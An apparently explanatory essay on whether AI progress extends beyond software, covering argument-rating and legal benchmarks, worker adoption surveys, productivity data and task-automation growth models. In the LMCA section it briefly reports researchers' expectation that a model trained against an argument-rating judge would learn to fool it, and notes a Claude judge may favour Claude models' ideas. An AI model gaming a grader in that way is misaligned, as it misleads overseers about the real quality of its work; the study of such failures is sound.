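Philosophy is among the hardest subjects to test automatically, since experts still disagree about most of its large questions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, avoided this problem by asking whether an argument is good, which is often easier to settle than whether its conclusion is true. In their test, LMCA, a model reads a short text defending a position and an objection to it, then rates the objection from 0 to 1. The researchers compare the model's ratings with those of experts.

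One of the texts claims to derive a moral duty from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of her beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated the strength of this objection at 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks. A second objection is that the other premise hides the moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts rated this objection at 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4 mistakenly rated the first objection at 0.9.

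By August 2026, LMCA had grown to 560 texts, 1,461 objections and 2,140 ratings. Epoch AI explains that a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Experts disagree among themselves, so the best possible score is probably about 85. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combined LMCA with two smaller tests. The best model on this index, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of a realistic maximum of about 91, and scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. The team loosely expected models to approach the best possible LMCA score in about a year. Todd extends the trend to the first half of 2028.

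This is good evidence that AI is making at least some progress at such work. It also fits the view that AI improves first at work that can be checked, even within philosophy. One of the smaller tests has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory with definite right answers. Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of them correctly, while the best models were still well below the limit on LMCA.

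LMCA's makers acknowledge that it has weaknesses. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the objections, so a high score partly means agreeing with her. Objections written by AI are mostly weak and the team's long ones are mostly strong, so a model could score well by recognising the style. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* examined this by training a small open model on a few hundred of the ratings. In one part of the data, the model gave 29 per cent of the worthless AI-written objections a mark of 0.9 or more before training, and none of them afterwards. Most of its improvement remained when the researchers reworded the objections, so a few hundred expert ratings were evidently enough to teach it something besides style. But the model learned to judge arguments rather than make them, and the researchers expect that a model trained to get high marks from such a judge would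 find ways to fool it.

Slight evidence also suggests that practice on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. Training with verifiable rewards has mostly taught models to reason at length before they answer. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues found that such reasoning usually didn't help on LMCA, but in the later experiment, reasoning before answering cut Claude Opus 4.8's ranking error from 0.065 to 0.050.

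Research taste is harder to measure. Todd cites a test in which a model designs experiments to improve another model at some task. A model with better taste designs experiments that reach the same result with less computing power. He says scores began to rise faster around the start of 2026.

Anthropic used 129 real sessions in which one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the researcher or the model had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64 per cent. Anthropic says neither figure means that Claude has better judgement than its researchers, because it deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. The rise is more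 informative, although the Claude judge may favour ideas from other Claude models.

### Law, medicine and office work

Todd's most striking figure comes from Harvey's legal benchmark. He writes that GPT-5.4 could not complete a single task in March 2026, but GPT-6.2 completed about 16 per cent in November. The two numbers come from different versions of the test. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), the source of the second number, warns against comparing its results with those from the earlier version, because Harvey has removed 17 criteria that no one could meet and Vals AI has given the agents better tools. Harvey only released the benchmark in May, so March is presumably when GPT-5.4 came out.

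Progress has still been fast. Blockchain News' *Harvey legal agent benchmark results* (2026) reports the first results from Harvey itself. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* is a stricter version of the benchmark that gives no credit to work containing a serious invented fact.

| Who ran the test | When | Best OpenAI general model | Best model overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, 2.1% | Claude Opus 4.7, 7.1% |
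| Vals AI | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 16.3% | Gemini 4 Argon, 27.1% |
| Artificial Analysis | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 15.0% | Astra for Law 6.2, 20.8% |

These percentages are low, and will probably rise quickly, because a task counts as complete only if the agent meets every criterion, and tasks have about 50 criteria on average. If failures were spread at random, a model that met 96.3 per cent of criteria would complete only 15 per cent of tasks (0.963⁵⁰ ≈ 0.15), while one that met 98.5 per cent would complete 47 per cent. A small improvement in legal work can therefore produce a large rise in the completion rate. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3 per cent of criteria and completed 27 per cent of tasks. It did better than 15 per cent because its failures were concentrated in fewer tasks.

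Grupen and colleagues defend the strict pass-or-fail rule by arguing that a memo that identifies only eight of ten risks is "materially incomplete", because the missing ones could change the deal. That is right if nobody reviews the memo, but a draft that meets 96 per cent of the criteria could already save a reviewing lawyer a lot of time. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gives another example of how pass-or-fail marks can hide progress. It compares 12 models from a three-year period on the same task, reproducing a piece of research. The ability seemed to appear suddenly, but a finer measure would have shown steady progress years before. The earliest attempts were so bad that a check would have had nothing to mark, so the task would have looked uncheckable.

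Progress is uneven between professions. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5 per cent of the legal tasks in Vals AI's test, but Artificial Analysis ranks it first at reviewing long medical records, with 43.9 per cent of its answers both complete and consistent with the record. The highest scores by any model in the medical test were 98.9 per cent for avoiding false statements but only 64.8 per cent for completeness.

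OpenAI's GDPval covers a wider range of work, with realistic tasks from 44 occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after the test came out, while AI's effects on the economy stayed small. Epoch AI attributes this gap partly to the tasks, which have to be clean and self-contained so that researchers can run the test often.

### Mathematics and forecasting

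Mathematics is the extreme case of a checkable subject, because a computer can verify every line of a proof written in a suitable formal language. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Even in mathematics, then, the model made no progress on roughly nine problems in ten, though progress on hundreds of open problems in one batch has no human equivalent.

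In July 2026 Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere near the "Eureka moments" of great scientists, with possible exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. Three months later OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find even roughly optimal solutions to many problems. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. That sounds a lot like creativity, so it undermines the idea that AI can't be creative, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that AI is creative mainly where its inventions can be checked.

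Mathematicians also do work that no proof checker can assess. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 Fields medalists accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that the real aim of mathematics is understanding.

Forecasting is different because no program can check an answer when it is given. Someone who predicts in May whether a government will fall by August has to weigh rumours, precedents and personalities. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. Their lead was 20 points in spring 2025.

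A delay of a few months is evidently not a major obstacle. Companies can also shorten it by training models on old questions, as long as the models can't look up what happened. This supports Todd's claim that checkability is a matter of degree. But Metaculus only asks questions that will have a clear answer by a set date, and there is no such date for a question like whether a school reform will make people's lives better.

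### Which tasks researchers can test

Any test of hard-to-check work needs a way to mark it, so researchers tend to test the parts that they can mark. LMCA uses arguments on which experts can largely agree. Harvey's agents look for planted problems in a fixed set of documents, whereas a real client may not know what the problem is. The test of research taste that Todd cites measures taste by how much computing it saves. Anthropic's claim about a single curve covers every capability that it "can measure", but Ord's guess is mostly about capabilities that Anthropic can't measure.

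Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* criticizes the AI field for failing to describe the full range of what people do, let alone measure it. The article opens with a joke that AI may solve the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, before it can reliably plan a weekend in Boston. AI helped prove the hypothesis in November 2026, but there is still no standard test for whether a weekend plan is good.

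This bias weakens Todd's argument more than Ord's. Todd says he can hardly find any kind of task on which AI is not improving rapidly, but he can only look at tasks that somebody has measured. This doesn't show that Ord is right, since a skill that nobody measures could be improving as fast as the rest. Some measurements are also less artificial than exams. Todd points to a *New York Times* quiz in which readers preferred AI prose to passages by famous authors more than half the time. The quiz recorded people's actual preferences, although liking a paragraph is a much smaller thing than admiring a novel.

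Researchers can run better tests if they are willing to pay for them. Narayanan's team has been giving AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that a group of scientists has already worked on for months but not yet published. Those scientists, who know the problem well, then judge what the agents produce. Because the work is unpublished, the agents can't find the answer online. Such a test costs far too much to run on every new model, let alone to repeat thousands of times as training.

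*9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues that tasks can be hard to check for quite different reasons. One commenter on the post expects AI to take over tasks much sooner if they are merely expensive to check. A company can buy more expert hours if the work is valuable enough, as Harvey did. Money helps less where people disagree about what a good result is, such as how strict a teacher should be or how much risk a dying patient should accept. On such questions, an AI could learn to please one group of judges and still look wrong to another.

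## How far AI has spread beyond software by late 2026

Tests measure what AI can do on tasks researchers choose, but AI changes only the work people use it for. AI companies have published several studies of how their customers use it, and two of the best known give opposite impressions of how much of that use is programming.

### Coding in the records of Claude and ChatGPT

Computer and mathematical occupations account for about 30 per cent of Claude use in Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), although they employ 4 per cent of American workers. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT found that programming made up 4.2 per cent of messages in June 2025. Nearly 80 per cent of conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing, according to a summary by Harvard's D3 institute. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 to 73 per cent during the study.

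Much of the difference comes from whose use the companies counted. OpenAI's study covered consumer accounts. A later update, *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), also covers only consumer plans and leaves out Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI acknowledges that such data probably under-represent business and technical uses. Claude may also have attracted more programmers.

The companies also measured different things. Anthropic gets its 30 per cent figure by matching each request to the occupation that normally does such work. When it sorted conversations by what Claude produced, code and other technical work made up only about a sixth, about the same as explanations (17 per cent) or documents and reports (15 per cent). For example, asking why a database is slow is a programmer's task, but Claude may respond with an explanation rather than code. These output figures also exclude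 Claude Code and cover only the chatbot and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

Another difference is that OpenAI counted single messages, whereas Anthropic counts whole conversations. This probably doesn't explain why OpenAI's figure for programming is so low. If fixing a program takes more messages than finding a recipe, counting messages should make programming's share look larger.

Changes over time are just as easy to misread. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* reports that between August 2025 and February 2026 the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18 per cent in the Claude chatbot but rose by 14 per cent in the service that other programs, including Claude Code, use to send requests to the model. Many programmers were moving from the chatbot to agents, so the fall did not mean they had lost interest in Claude. Many casual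 users had also joined after Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl, which raised the share of personal conversations.

People also use coding agents for work outside the software industry, so treating all AI-written code as an effect on that industry misses some of the agents' effects on other work. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes how Andrew Hall, a professor at Stanford's business school, had Claude Code update his five-year-old paper on voting by mail. The agent may well have written code to do this, but the purpose was political science. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* states that the number of individual Codex users who are not developers had risen 137-fold since August 2025, faster than the number of developers. A 137-fold rise can start from very few people, so it doesn't show how common such use is.

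Even complete records of chats would not show how far AI had spread through each occupation. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) explain that a task's share of chats depends on three things multiplied together:

share of chats ∝ how common the task is × share of workers who use AI for it × chats needed each time

Suppose letter-writing is ten times as common as programming, but programmers are twice as likely to use AI and need five times as many chats. The two tasks would then have equal shares of chats (10 × ½ × ⅕ = 1), and nobody could tell from those shares that programmers had taken up AI more.

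### What workers report

Surveys can avoid this problem because they also reach people who do not use AI. Bick and colleagues survey about 5,000 American adults each quarter. They show each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and ask which ones the worker does and which ones AI regularly helps with. In May 2026, 45 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33 per cent in August 2024. The rates below combine four surveys from August 2025 to May 2026.

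| Occupation | Workers who use AI for their job |
|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 81% |
| Public relations specialists | 80% |
| Personal financial advisers | 80% |
| Chief executives | 80% |
| Special education teachers | 71% |
| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | 49% |
| Customer service representatives | 30% |
| Medical secretaries and assistants | 17% |
| Licensed practical nurses | 10% |
| Animal caretakers | 5% |

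These figures count against the simplest version of the software view, in which hardly anyone outside software has much use for AI. Financial advisers are about as likely to use it as programmers are. The tasks for which workers most often use AI are reading documents for technical information (61 per cent of those who do the task) and preparing research reports (61 per cent), just ahead of designing computer systems (60 per cent). No worker in the survey reported using AI to drive a truck, take samples from patients or prepare a treatment room.

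Some of the surprising rates may be flukes. The researchers included any occupation with at least 20 respondents, and with only 20, a true rate of 40 per cent could come out near 60 by chance. That is a reason to be careful with their figure of 61 per cent for construction equipment operators.

A summary for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But among the workers who do a given task, the share using AI for it exceeds half in fewer than 3 per cent of tasks and never reaches 70 per cent. Even programmers, then, nearly all of whom use AI for something, use it for different parts of the job.

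Shallow use could deepen as people gain experience. Workers did 4.7 tasks on average, and those who were already using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more of them than similar workers who had started since. Keen people may have started sooner, so Bick and colleagues also looked at workers whose other tasks happened to be ones for which AI is popular. If a worker's use of AI on other tasks was 10 percentage points higher for this reason, the chance of using it on any given task was 5 to 7 points higher. This supports the idea that people who learn to use AI for one task then try it on others, so AI could spread through a job even if the models didn't improve.

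Among workers who use AI at work, however, the average time spent using it each week stayed flat between November 2024 and May 2026. New users may have started with light use, which lowered the average while existing users did more. Time spent using AI is also becoming a poorer measure of how much work it does, because an agent can work for hours while its user does something else.

### Why the effects on jobs and productivity are small so far

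Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve compiled much of the American evidence, most of it available by June 2026. They conclude that most firms use AI not very intensively or not at all. Estimates of the share of firms using it range from about 20 per cent in a Census Bureau survey to between 58 and 78 per cent in others. Carollo and colleagues attribute the range to differences in question wording, the choice of firms and how those firms are weighted.

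Weighting alone can greatly change a survey's estimate of AI use. In a hypothetical economy with 90 firms of 10 people and 10 firms of 1,000, if all the large firms and 10 of the small ones use AI, that is 20 per cent of firms, but they employ 93 per cent of workers. A headline about "companies using AI" therefore means little unless readers know whether the survey weighted companies by size.

The paper's figures on workers agree with those of Bick and colleagues. More than 40 per cent of workers use AI in their jobs, but only about 10 per cent do so every day. Large firms and young firms use it most, as do firms in information services, finance and professional services. Firms usually use it in a few departments, such as computing, marketing or personnel. They use it relatively little in research and development, where it might do most for long-run growth.

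This explains much of why the effect on productivity is small. In the model that Bick and colleagues use, each task's contribution to the economy-wide gain is its share of all work, times the share of workers who use AI for it, times the increase in those workers' productivity. If AI helped with tasks that make up 20 per cent of all work, and 30 per cent of workers used it for them and became 25 per cent more productive at them, output would rise by 1.5 per cent (0.20 × 0.30 × 0.25). Spread over three years, that rise would be hard to distinguish from the effects of everything else that changes productivity.

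Like Narayanan and Kapoor, the Federal Reserve staff think firms need to reorganise and spend money on training before they gain much from AI. They think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually, so their small figures don't mean they expect AI to transform mainly software.

EIG's *Understanding AI and productivity* dates the recent pickup in American productivity growth to mid-2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, which fits the staff's view that AI did not start it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, believes AI is now adding a little to productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

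Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at American firms, who reported that AI had made their firms more productive and expected further gains, especially in finance and skilled services. Measured gains were smaller than the executives perceived. Some of the difference may be wishful thinking, but some may be delay, because the benefits seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than lower costs, and a better product can take time to show up in sales.

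The clearest effect on jobs is among the young. Carollo and colleagues cite research in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to older workers in the same occupations and to workers in less exposed ones. *The AI Economy Is Booming, but Who's Actually Creating Value?* (Solis, 2026) reports a gap of 19 per cent in the August 2026 revision of a Stanford study of this kind. The gap came mostly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals. Exposed occupations include customer service as well as programming, so this is some evidence of an effect outside software, but a single figure for all exposed occupations can't show how large that effect is. These occupations also make up a limited share of all jobs, which is one reason overall employment has barely moved.

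Another finding in Solis's article fits the software view better. Researchers at Ramp and Revelio Labs followed nearly 22,000 American companies and found that those spending most heavily on AI had 10.2 per cent more office staff two years after adopting it. Nearly all of that growth was in the technology sector. Many of the companies were small and backed by venture capital, so they may have been both hiring quickly and buying AI because investors had given them money to grow.

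AI's largest measured effects outside software have come from building it rather than using it. Companies announced plans for more than $1 trillion of new American data centres in 2025, compared with nearly $300 billion in 2024. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that data-centre construction had raised American output by only about 0.3 per cent, because most of the money went on imported equipment. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brought the estimate to 0.6 per cent. The boom has also made some electronics more expensive. Prices in the consumer category that includes video, audio and computing equipment rose by nearly 8 per cent in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3 per cent a year. Builders, power companies and shoppers would have felt these effects even if the data centres turned out to be useless.

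### How much of the extra code becomes useful software

If AI transforms any industry, it should be software. Two studies from 2026 give different answers about how much more software people are getting, because they measure different stages of the work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which suggests that the developers had not simply submitted more broken code. But they could also have raised the count by splitting one change into two or by making pointless changes, which the firm would have had little reason to reverse.

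MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent and software releases by 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release involved more than twice as much coding as before.

Some of the extra work may still have been useful. A release might contain more features than it used to, and a program written for one office may be very useful there even if nobody else downloads it. People also have limited time for new apps, however good they are. But these results make it hard to argue that a large amount of AI-written code means an equally large benefit for the people who use software.

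*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examines work at a company that uses AI for nearly everything. By August 2026, its interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Staff produced more code per person, closed more sales and processed more contracts, and the same employees produced more as they took up new AI tools. But even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many now spend time building tools to keep track of the agents instead.

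This is the best hint so far of how the gap between activity and output might appear in other fields, although Anthropic is a very unusual employer. Processing a contract is an activity, like submitting a code change, and doing it faster helps only if someone was waiting for the contract. A completed sale is closer to a result, but demand for Anthropic's product was soaring anyway.

How much of the increase in activity turns into output will probably depend on what has to happen after AI has done its part. A translated manual is nearly finished once the translation is accurate, so most of the time AI saves on it is a real gain. A lawyer's draft still needs review, negotiation and perhaps a court hearing. In programming, automatic tests catch many mistakes with little effort, yet most of the increase in coding activity did not lead to more releases. Fields without such tests could easily do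 worse. A rise in AI-written legal memos or medical notes therefore does not necessarily mean a proportional benefit to clients and patients.

Students already seem to be acting on what they expect AI to do to programming. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, undergraduate programmes lost 18 per cent of their students and graduate programmes 27 per cent, while total undergraduate enrolment across all subjects rose slightly that autumn. Press reports attribute the decline to AI and a shortage of entry-level jobs. That is plausible for undergraduates, but graduate programmes also depend on foreign students, who may have stayed away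 for other reasons. The figures measure students' expectations rather than the number of software jobs.

### Law, finance and hurricanes

Legal work is one of the better examples of real demand for AI outside software. Todd reports that spending on AI for law roughly tripled in 2026. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because law firms are paying for something they find useful or hope to find useful. But higher spending doesn't show whether their clients pay less or get better advice.

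In finance, the evidence is mostly testimony. In January 2026 Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, called most of AI's output "garbage". Four months later he said that AI agents were doing in hours or days work that had taken people with master's degrees and doctorates in finance weeks or months. His earlier scepticism makes this more persuasive than the same claim from an AI company. But he was describing how quickly the analysis gets done, which doesn't show that the fund now makes better investments. If its rivals use the same agents, it may gain no advantage.

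Hurricane forecasting is the strongest case of the three because people outside the profession need the result. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are, on average, about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. An extra day can greatly help a town that has to evacuate. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and counts DeepMind's among its best tools.

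Storm forecasting also has several of the features that make programming suitable for AI. Its inputs and outputs are data, decades of past weather are available for training, and each forecast can be checked within days. The center already had experts and procedures for using computer forecasts, so it could add a better model without reorganising. This success is good evidence that AI can help well beyond software in fields with those features, but much weaker evidence about fields that lack them, such as running a school. Even with better hurricane forecasts, officials still have to persuade people to leave their homes.

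### How to tell a beginning from a limit

AI has changed programming more than other work, but we should expect this on either view. Its effects would be concentrated in software in 2026 if it will only ever be very useful there, but also if it will eventually transform most work, because programmers had the tools and the training data first. Its use by millions of people outside software doesn't settle the debate either, since they may never use it for more than emails and summaries.

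The two possibilities do predict different patterns over the next few years, especially in occupations outside software where nearly everyone already uses AI.

| Outside software | If AI mostly stops at software | If software only came first | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks for which most workers use AI | Remain rare | Become common | Under 3% of all tasks |
| AI use among people who already have it | Levels off | Keeps deepening | More tasks with experience; average hours flat |
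| Output per worker where adoption is high | Grows no faster than elsewhere | Pulls ahead after a few years | No clear sign |

Output per worker is the most telling of these measures, because the other two could rise a great deal while customers noticed little, as happened with coding activity and downloads. Financial advisers and public relations specialists are worth watching because they use AI about as often as programmers do but make a different product. If advisers could serve many more clients equally well, or charge much less for the same advice, while occupations that use little AI showed no such change, that would suggest the transformation had only begun with software. If AI had made programmers far more productive by 2030 but advisers hardly at all, even though nearly all advisers had used it for years, the software view would look much stronger.

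Both sides would have to agree on the date beforehand, because anyone who expects a slow transformation can always ask for another ten years. They would also need to examine the reasons for any low use. Based on ratings of what language models can do in each job, Bick and colleagues would have expected 61 per cent of medical secretaries to use AI, but only 17 per cent do. The researchers point to the sensitive records that such occupations handle. If that is the main reason, better models alone will not bring AI into those offices, but a change in privacy rules, or a system that hospitals trust with patients' records, might do so fairly quickly.

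## How much output grows when only some tasks are automated

AI had added little to productivity by late 2026, partly because people used it for only a few of their tasks. Several economists calculate that even if AI became perfect at certain tasks and everyone used it for them, output would rise much less than one might expect, because the tasks left to people would limit it. If they are right, AI could take over programming completely and make the economy only slightly richer.

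### A kitchen firm with free plans

A small firm that fits kitchens might employ a designer to draw the plans and a fitter to install the cupboards, with each accounting for half its costs. Each kitchen needs one plan and one week of fitting. If AI could draw perfect plans for free, the firm would still finish only one kitchen a week. Fitting is a weak link, a task that production cannot do without, so slow progress on it limits growth in output.

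Most firms have a little more flexibility than this. Better plans might save the fitter some time, so extra design could replace a little fitting. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If design becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to fitting, the firm uses about σ per cent more design for each hour of fitting. When σ is zero, the firm always uses the two in the same proportion. When it is below one, both are essential, and one fitter can produce only a limited number of kitchens even with unlimited design. When it is one or above, one fitter with unlimited design could produce unlimited kitchens, which is absurd.

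The usual formula, with every quantity measured relative to today, is:

output = [s × design^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s) × fitting^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here s is design's cost share. When σ and s are both 0.5, ten times as much design gives 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times as many kitchens. Unlimited design gives only twice as many, so the firm gets most of the benefit long before the AI is perfect.

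The formula also gives a general rule for what happens when one task becomes unlimited and everything else stays as it was:

1. Today every quantity equals 1, so the two terms in the brackets are s and 1 − s, and output is 1.
2. If σ is below one, the power (σ−1)/σ is negative. The more of the task AI supplies, the smaller its term becomes, and with an unlimited supply the term disappears.
3. Only 1 − s remains in the brackets, so output rises by the factor (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

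In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply this rule to software, which they note makes up only about 2 per cent of American output. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 per cent (1 ÷ 0.98); with σ at 0.8, it would raise output by 8.4 per cent (1 ÷ 0.98⁴). Free software alone would raise output tenfold only if σ were above 0.99.

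The 2 per cent share is approximate because it is based on the publishing industry, which includes newspapers as well as software companies but not programmers who work for banks and hospitals. Doubling the share would only double the gain, to about 4 per cent when σ is 0.5.

### What the freed workers do next

This rule assumes the kitchen designer stays idle. If the designer learns to fit cupboards, the firm has two fitters and can finish twice as many kitchens. In general, if a share s of all people and equipment used to do the automated task, spreading them over the remaining tasks raises the amount of each task done, and therefore output, by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Combining this with the earlier rule gives a total gain of (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)).

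Narayanan estimates that instant coding would let a software team finish at most 50 per cent more work, which is an example of this with s at one third and σ at zero.

The table applies both rules to software and to a third of the economy, roughly the share that Jones and Tonetti assume all cognitive labour earns. The first four rows show the factor by which output grows.

| | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
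|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) becomes free; nobody moves | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| Software becomes free; everyone moves | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.11 |
| A third of costs become free; nobody moves | 1.19 | 1.50 | 5.06 |
| A third of costs become free; everyone moves | 1.78 | 2.25 | 7.59 |
| Share that must become free for tenfold output; nobody moves | 99.5% | 90% | 44% |
| Share that must become free for tenfold output; everyone moves | 80% | 68% | 37% |

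Automating software adds little to output under every assumption in the table, but the gain from automating all cognitive work depends on the assumptions. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3 and, in this calculation, leave everything else unchanged, so they find that AI doing all cognitive work for free would raise output by less than a fifth. Letting the freed workers move to other jobs would raise the gain to 78 per cent. The actual gain would probably start near the lower number and rise over the years, since few accountants can become electricians quickly and office buildings can't be used to install kitchens.

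Even the lower number is not trivial by historical standards, since British output per worker rose by only about 16 per cent between 1770 and 1820. But it is far smaller than the rise in world income per person since 1800, which was well over tenfold. It is also a one-time gain, because the same tasks can't be automated again.

Jones and Tonetti choose a low σ for two reasons. First, studies estimate the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers at about 0.3 on average, with recent estimates between 0.4 and 0.7, and in Jones and Tonetti's model σ between tasks must be lower still. Second, the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent recently, even though computing power became far cheaper and more plentiful. If σ were above one, the fall in price should have led firms to buy so much more computing that its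 share rose.

Economists disagree on the value, however. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* and note that published estimates range from below to above one. Charles Jones co-wrote both papers.

### Seventy years of automation

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* uses a model in which either a machine or a person can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A firm therefore automates a task when the machine's cost falls to the worker's, so the switch itself saves nothing. The benefit comes later, because machines keep getting better at their tasks while people improve slowly. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people in every industry they studied. On this reasoning, a company that replaced a clerk in 2026 with an AI agent that cost about as much would gain little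 at first, and more each year as agents became cheaper.

They then imagined that machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks. They calculated that this would have removed at least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity in American private business between 1950 and 2023. By 2023 machines would have become so cheap at their old tasks that their share of income would have been almost nothing, compared with an actual 42 per cent, and further improvements would hardly have mattered. This supports the software view's claim that AI would soon stop adding much to growth if it only got better at programming. But it also casts doubt on the assumption that AI will stay mainly in software, because past machines did take over new tasks.

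The 87 per cent figure relies on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation. Nobody has kept records of which tasks machines did in each decade, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took over each one. Its answers imply that machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". With σ at 0.1, the lost growth falls from 87 to 57 per cent. If automation ran at half the pace ChatGPT reported, machines' estimated lead over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the paper gives no figure for lost growth in that case.

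To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a loop in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. They run the model with two sets of assumptions.

| | AI continues the historical pattern | Every machine improves as fast as computers have |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
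| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

"Infinite" means that the equations break down, so the useful result is how long even this extreme case takes. These figures, from the March 2026 version, are not settled. In Jones and Tonetti's January version, output under the historical pattern was 19 per cent above trend in 2060 instead of 13 per cent. In a later version, growth in the fast case reaches 13 per cent by 2040.

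Long-run growth depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. Under the historical pattern, the two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so an economist in 2080 might still be unable to tell from growth figures whether some tasks will always need people.

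### Jones's essay

Jones made the argument for a wider audience in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026. Its main example, as summarised by the journal's managing editor on the blog Conversable Economist, is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The shuttle exploded because rubber seals called O-rings had gone brittle in the cold, and the quality of its other parts made no difference.

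American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time, apparently without changing the long-run rate. Jones considers the possibility that such inventions kept growth from slowing, and that AI is merely the next one. He also calculates that if AI took over 50 per cent of all inputs to the economy, output would rise by 19 per cent, which matches the first rule above with σ at 0.2. This result again assumes that the freed inputs don't move to other tasks. If they did, the same σ would give a gain of 138 per cent.

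The essay is less dismissive of AI than this number suggests. In slides for a talk in May, Jones says AI will, he believes, change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also thinks that weak links delay AI's benefits but could make its dangers arrive sooner. Improving the economy a lot requires progress on nearly every task, but disrupting just one can be enough to do damage. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help a criminal hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. This is a serious objection to the view that AI confined to software would have only small effects elsewhere.

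Jones says that his perspective "will likely prove to be incorrect on many dimensions" (quoted in Kling, 2026, *AI Links, 8/21/2026*).

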